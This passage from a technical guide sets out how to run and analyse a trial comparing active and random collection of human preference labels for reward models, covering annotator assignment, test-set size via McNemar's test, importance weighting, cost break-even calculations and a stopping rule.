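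The two arms also need the same annotators. For rating translation systems, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the same person rate every system's output for a given text, and that all raters do an equal share. In this trial, each annotator can label equal numbers of pairs from each arm, in mixed batches, without knowing which arm a pair belongs to. Mixed batches hide any loss of accuracy from seeing only hard pairs, so a developer who plans to use unmixed batches later has to test for that loss separately.

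Random collection should also get the best available training recipe. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that active selection improved on random selection by only 1–4% on three image datasets, while altering the training images and pretraining the network improved results by up to 60%. Some active rules still helped slightly when added to the best recipe, so the methods can be combined. But comparing an active arm with a poorly trained random arm can overstate the benefit of active selection.

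### Why the test pairs must be random

Accuracy on actively chosen pairs depends mostly on which pairs the rule chose. If reward gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, even a perfect model matches only about 56% of single human verdicts. If every gap exceeds 3, it matches more than 95%. So if a developer tested each arm on a held-out tenth of its own pairs, a rule that selects close pairs would score worse than one that selects clear pairs, even if both produced the same reward model.

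The developer should set aside random prompts before the trial starts, keep them out of the pool, and generate test pairs from them in the usual way. Testing both models on the active arm's pairs would not be fair, because those pairs overrepresent the regions where the active arm has the most training data and underrepresent everything the selection rule ignored.

Even on random pairs, annotator noise limits a reward model's measured accuracy. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two annotators picked the same winner 72.1% of the time. By the earlier formula, the best possible classifier would match between 72% and 83% of such verdicts, so a reward model that matches 70% may have little room to improve.

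### How many test comparisons

When two models pick the same winner, they are both right or both wrong. Only the pairs on which they disagree can show which is more accurate. McNemar's test, the standard test for this comparison, counts how many of those disagreements each model wins. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, show that its power, the chance of detecting a real difference, depends on the number of test items, the difference in accuracy and how often the models disagree. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of test comparisons is about

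n = 7.85 · D/δ²,

where D is the share of pairs on which the models disagree and δ is the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, a one-point difference means that one model wins on 5.5% of all pairs and the other on 4.5%. Detecting it takes about 7,800 comparisons. A two-point difference takes about 2,000.

Testing each model on its own random pairs would be far less efficient, requiring about 33,000 comparisons per model to detect a one-point difference at an accuracy of about 70%. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question.

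Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 2,000 comparisons and a true difference of one point, the test has only about 29% power. A result is significant only if the measured difference is at least 1.4 points, and significant results that favour the better model average about 1.8 points.

#### Labelling only the disagreements

The developer can run both models on 7,800 unlabelled pairs and buy labels only for the 780 or so on which they disagree. This gives the same estimate of the difference in accuracy for a tenth of the price, though it doesn't show how accurate either model is overall. Running the models first also lets the developer learn D before buying any test labels.

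Researchers disagree about whether to collect more pairs or more labels per pair. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item when the budget is fixed, but *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons more reproducible. The better choice depends on whether results vary more between pairs or between annotators.

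Suppose two annotators agree on only 55% of the disputed pairs, because most are close. With K labels per pair, the variance for each pair is proportional to 0.1 + 0.9/K. Using three labels instead of one reduces this from 1 to 0.4, so the test needs about 3,100 pairs, and the 310 disputed ones need about 940 labels. That is 20% more labels than with one per pair, but the repeats show which disagreements involve real preferences. Each model's score on a pair should be the share of annotators who agree with it, because scoring against the majority vote would give a 51–49 pair too much weight.

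#### Labels that are not independent

Several test pairs from one prompt give less information than the same number from different prompts. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it had seemed. Using one pair per prompt avoids this problem.

Using the same annotators repeatedly has a similar effect. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated model comparisons using comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, the smallest number of labels that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The simulation covered only a few label counts, so the fivefold increase is approximate.

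The trial uses each label to score both reward models, so careless labelling does not favour either one. But an annotator who likes long answers will repeatedly favour whichever model scores long answers higher. Dividing 940 labels among 50 people limits each person's influence, and the error bars should be clustered by annotator.

A language model is a risky replacement for these annotators. Jha found that judge models reversed their preference on 24.5% to 44.6% of comparisons when the responses were shown in the opposite order. A developer who uses one should at least show it every pair in both orders.

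### Why to test early, and more than once

If excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, the same saving in labels makes a smaller difference in accuracy as training continues. The table assumes that random collection needs 1.4 times as many labels as active querying and that the models disagree on 10% of pairs.

| Excess error of the random arm | Difference in accuracy | Test comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
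| 10% | 2.9 points | 960 |
| 3.5% | 1.0 point | 7,800 |
| 1% | 0.29 points | 96,000 |

Models usually disagree more early in training than later, so the real contrast is smaller than this. Still, a trial near the end of collection could easily miss a worthwhile saving.

The developer can estimate the random arm's excess error by training another model on half its labels. Under the same assumption, halving the data doubles the excess error, so the resulting drop in accuracy equals the excess error of the full arm. If the drop is 3.5 points and the active arm leads by one point, the active arm's excess error is 2.5 points, and random collection would need an estimated 3.5/2.5, or 1.4, times as many labels to match it.

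McNemar's test compares two particular reward models, but the developer wants to compare two ways of collecting data. Accuracy also varies with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one setting of *Random Is Hard to Beat*, random selection averaged a win rate of 60.9% and active selection 61.5%. The standard deviations over three runs were 3.2 and 1.7 points, so the difference of 0.6 points has a standard error of about 2.1.

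If reward models trained in the same way vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, detecting a one-point difference takes about nine runs per arm, even with an unlimited test set. Retraining on the same labels requires only compute, but it misses the variation due to which pairs the rule happened to select. To include that variation, the developer can split each arm into several smaller runs with different starting samples and combine all the labels afterwards. Smaller runs have larger excess errors, which makes a saving easier to detect, but their results also vary more.

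A developer can check the whole procedure with a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs one by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. For reward models, the developer would compare two trained on separate random samples. If their scores often differ by a point, a one-point lead for the active arm is weak evidence.

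Testing several selection rules also raises the chance of a false positive. With four rules, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can approach 20%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction for this problem and can calculate how large the test needs to be.

### Bias in the training data

Active selection also changes what the reward model learns. Suppose 90% of the pool is everyday chat and 10% is medical questions, but the selection rule divides its labels roughly equally between them. Ordinary training gives medical questions about five times the weight they have in the pool. This does little harm if the model can fit both kinds well, but if it has to compromise, it will fit medical questions better and chat worse than it would with random collection.

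#### Importance weights

Importance weighting corrects this by giving more weight to pairs that the rule was unlikely to choose. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the learner considers pairs one at a time and queries each with some probability p. Each label is weighted by 1/p, so the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss over the whole source.

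Weighting the labels increases variance. Suppose the learner considers 10,000 pairs from the example and queries chat with probability 0.05 and medical questions with probability 0.5. It collects about 450 chat labels with a weight of 20 each and 500 medical labels with a weight of 2 each. One careless verdict on chat counts as much as ten medical verdicts. For estimating an overall average, the 950 weighted labels are only about as precise as 550 random ones.

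Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if the probability of querying a pair never falls below p, active collection needs at most 2/p² times as many labels as random collection. When p is 0.1, this bound allows 200 times as many. Their main algorithm avoids such a large increase by querying a pair more often when the remaining candidate models differ more in their loss on it, and its guarantee is never much worse than that of random collection.

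*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) provides weights for choosing from a fixed pool without repetition. When the pool is much larger than the budget, a pair that the rule is ten times as likely to choose as a random draw gets a weight of about 0.1. The method requires every remaining pair to have some chance of selection, but a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives the others none. A simple fix is to choose a fixed share of pairs at random. A 20% share limits the weights to about 5, and a 5% share to about 20.

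Unbiased weights do not always improve the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that they helped linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks, where the bias from active selection can counteract overfitting. The weights can also hurt a simple model with the wrong formula. In the earlier example with three levels of complexity, exact weights would bring back the fit obtained from random pairs, which has the wrong winner at the middle level. A developer should therefore train with and without weights and choose between the two models using validation pairs separate from the final test set.

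#### A final sample and a random share

Weights do not remove every effect of adaptive collection. Suppose annotators are evenly divided on a pair, and the learner stops after one label if that label favours the first response but otherwise asks for a second. It then records 100% support for the first response half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 0% a quarter of the time. The average is 62.5%, although the true figure is 50%.

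Zhao and Jun's algorithm ends by collecting fresh labels because of effects like this. They note that many related algorithms can skip this step because those algorithms only have to identify the best option, while a reward model needs valid bounds on the final estimates. In the trial, the separate test set provides valid evidence without a second set of training labels.

The developer should still keep a random share throughout the main collection, both to limit the weights and to catch confident mistakes. Random pairs may also be more useful for training a different model later, because *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that an active selection still differs from a random one after weighting. If an active label is worth 1.4 random ones, keeping 20% of labels random lowers the average value per label only from 1.4 to 1.32 random labels.

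### The break-even calculation

Active querying pays if

labels saved × price per label > selection compute + cost of delay + extra time on hard pairs + pilot and test labels.

Suppose the project that would need 20,000 random labels has a true saving factor of 1.4. After the trial, it continues with 80% active and 20% random labels, so it needs about 15,500 training labels in total and saves 4,485. Suppose also that hard pairs take 10% longer, the pilot used 900 repeat labels, and the tests use 1,000. Selection costs $1,000 in compute, and eight extra rounds of two days each delay the project at $500 a day.

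| | Crowd labels at $1.40 | Expert labels at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels saved | +$6,280 | +$179,400 |
| Extra time on hard pairs | −$1,570 | −$44,840 |
| Pilot repeats | −$1,260 | −$36,000 |
| Test labels | −$1,400 | −$40,000 |
| Selection compute | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Delay | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Net | −$6,950 | +$49,560 |

The break-even price is about $6 per label. Delay is the largest cost with crowd labels, and the crowd project would roughly break even if a single extra round produced the same saving.

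Expensive labels don't guarantee a gain, because they also make the pilot and the test more expensive. With a saving factor of 1.4 and trial arms that each use 10% of the planned budget, a project that needs fewer than about 11,000 random labels loses money however much each label costs. If rare kinds of prompt raise the factor to 3, the minimum falls to about 3,500 labels. A smaller project has to run a cheaper trial or choose a method that doesn't need a trial.

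Compute usually costs much less than human labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* concludes that active selection's 20-fold increase in time per cycle is hard to justify, but even if all 625 training steps in a run needed a full cycle, the extra time would be about 30 hours on one processor. That would cost $120 at $4 an hour, while 10,000 human comparisons cost at least $13,000. Retraining a large reward model after every batch could cost much more. Werner and colleagues added 500 labels per round, so collecting 30,000 labels required about 60 training runs.

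### Warning signs

The random share also provides a baseline for spotting problems during the main collection.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels keep going to ties | The rule treats a predicted tie as uncertainty that more labels can remove | Whether repeat labels ever settle these pairs; if not, drop them once their gaps are known closely enough |
| Annotators agree less | Closer pairs if only the active share changes; fatigue, new staff or changed standards if the random share changes too | Agreement on pairs repeated from earlier batches |
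| One topic crowds out others | Unusual features, garbled text or a topic on which people hold opposed values | Test accuracy on that topic; if it is not improving, limit the topic's share |
| The gain vanishes when a new model writes the responses | The selected pairs taught the reward model about the old model's habits | A small random test set of responses from the new model |

The last problem is likely in RLHF, because training against the reward model changes the responses it has to score. A developer who expects to replace the language model should include responses from its early versions in the pool.

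### A stopping rule

The developer should fix the decision rule before seeing any results. The rule should count only future costs, because the pilot and test labels will already be paid for. If the compute and delay in the example still lie ahead, continuing with active querying requires a saving factor of at least about 1.12 with expert labels and 2.4 with crowd labels. At an excess error of 3.5%, these factors correspond to leads over random collection of about 0.4 and 2 points.

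A workable rule is:

1. Continue with active querying if its measured lead is at least the break-even value and the confidence interval excludes zero.
2. Return to random collection if the whole interval lies below the break-even value.
3. Otherwise, add training runs and fresh test pairs at the same arm size, and look once more. If the result is still unclear, collect at random.

Checking the results twice raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%. Using 97.5% confidence intervals at both checks keeps it below 5%, but requires about a fifth more test comparisons. Enlarging the arms before the second check would make a difference harder to detect, because the same saving would produce a smaller lead.

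An early gain may not last, so the developer should repeat the comparison about halfway through the main collection. By then the random share will contain over a thousand new labels. The developer can train one model on the trial data plus these labels, train another on the trial data plus an equal number of new active labels, and compare the two on fresh test pairs. If the active model no longer leads by the break-even amount, the developer should spend the rest of the budget on random pairs.
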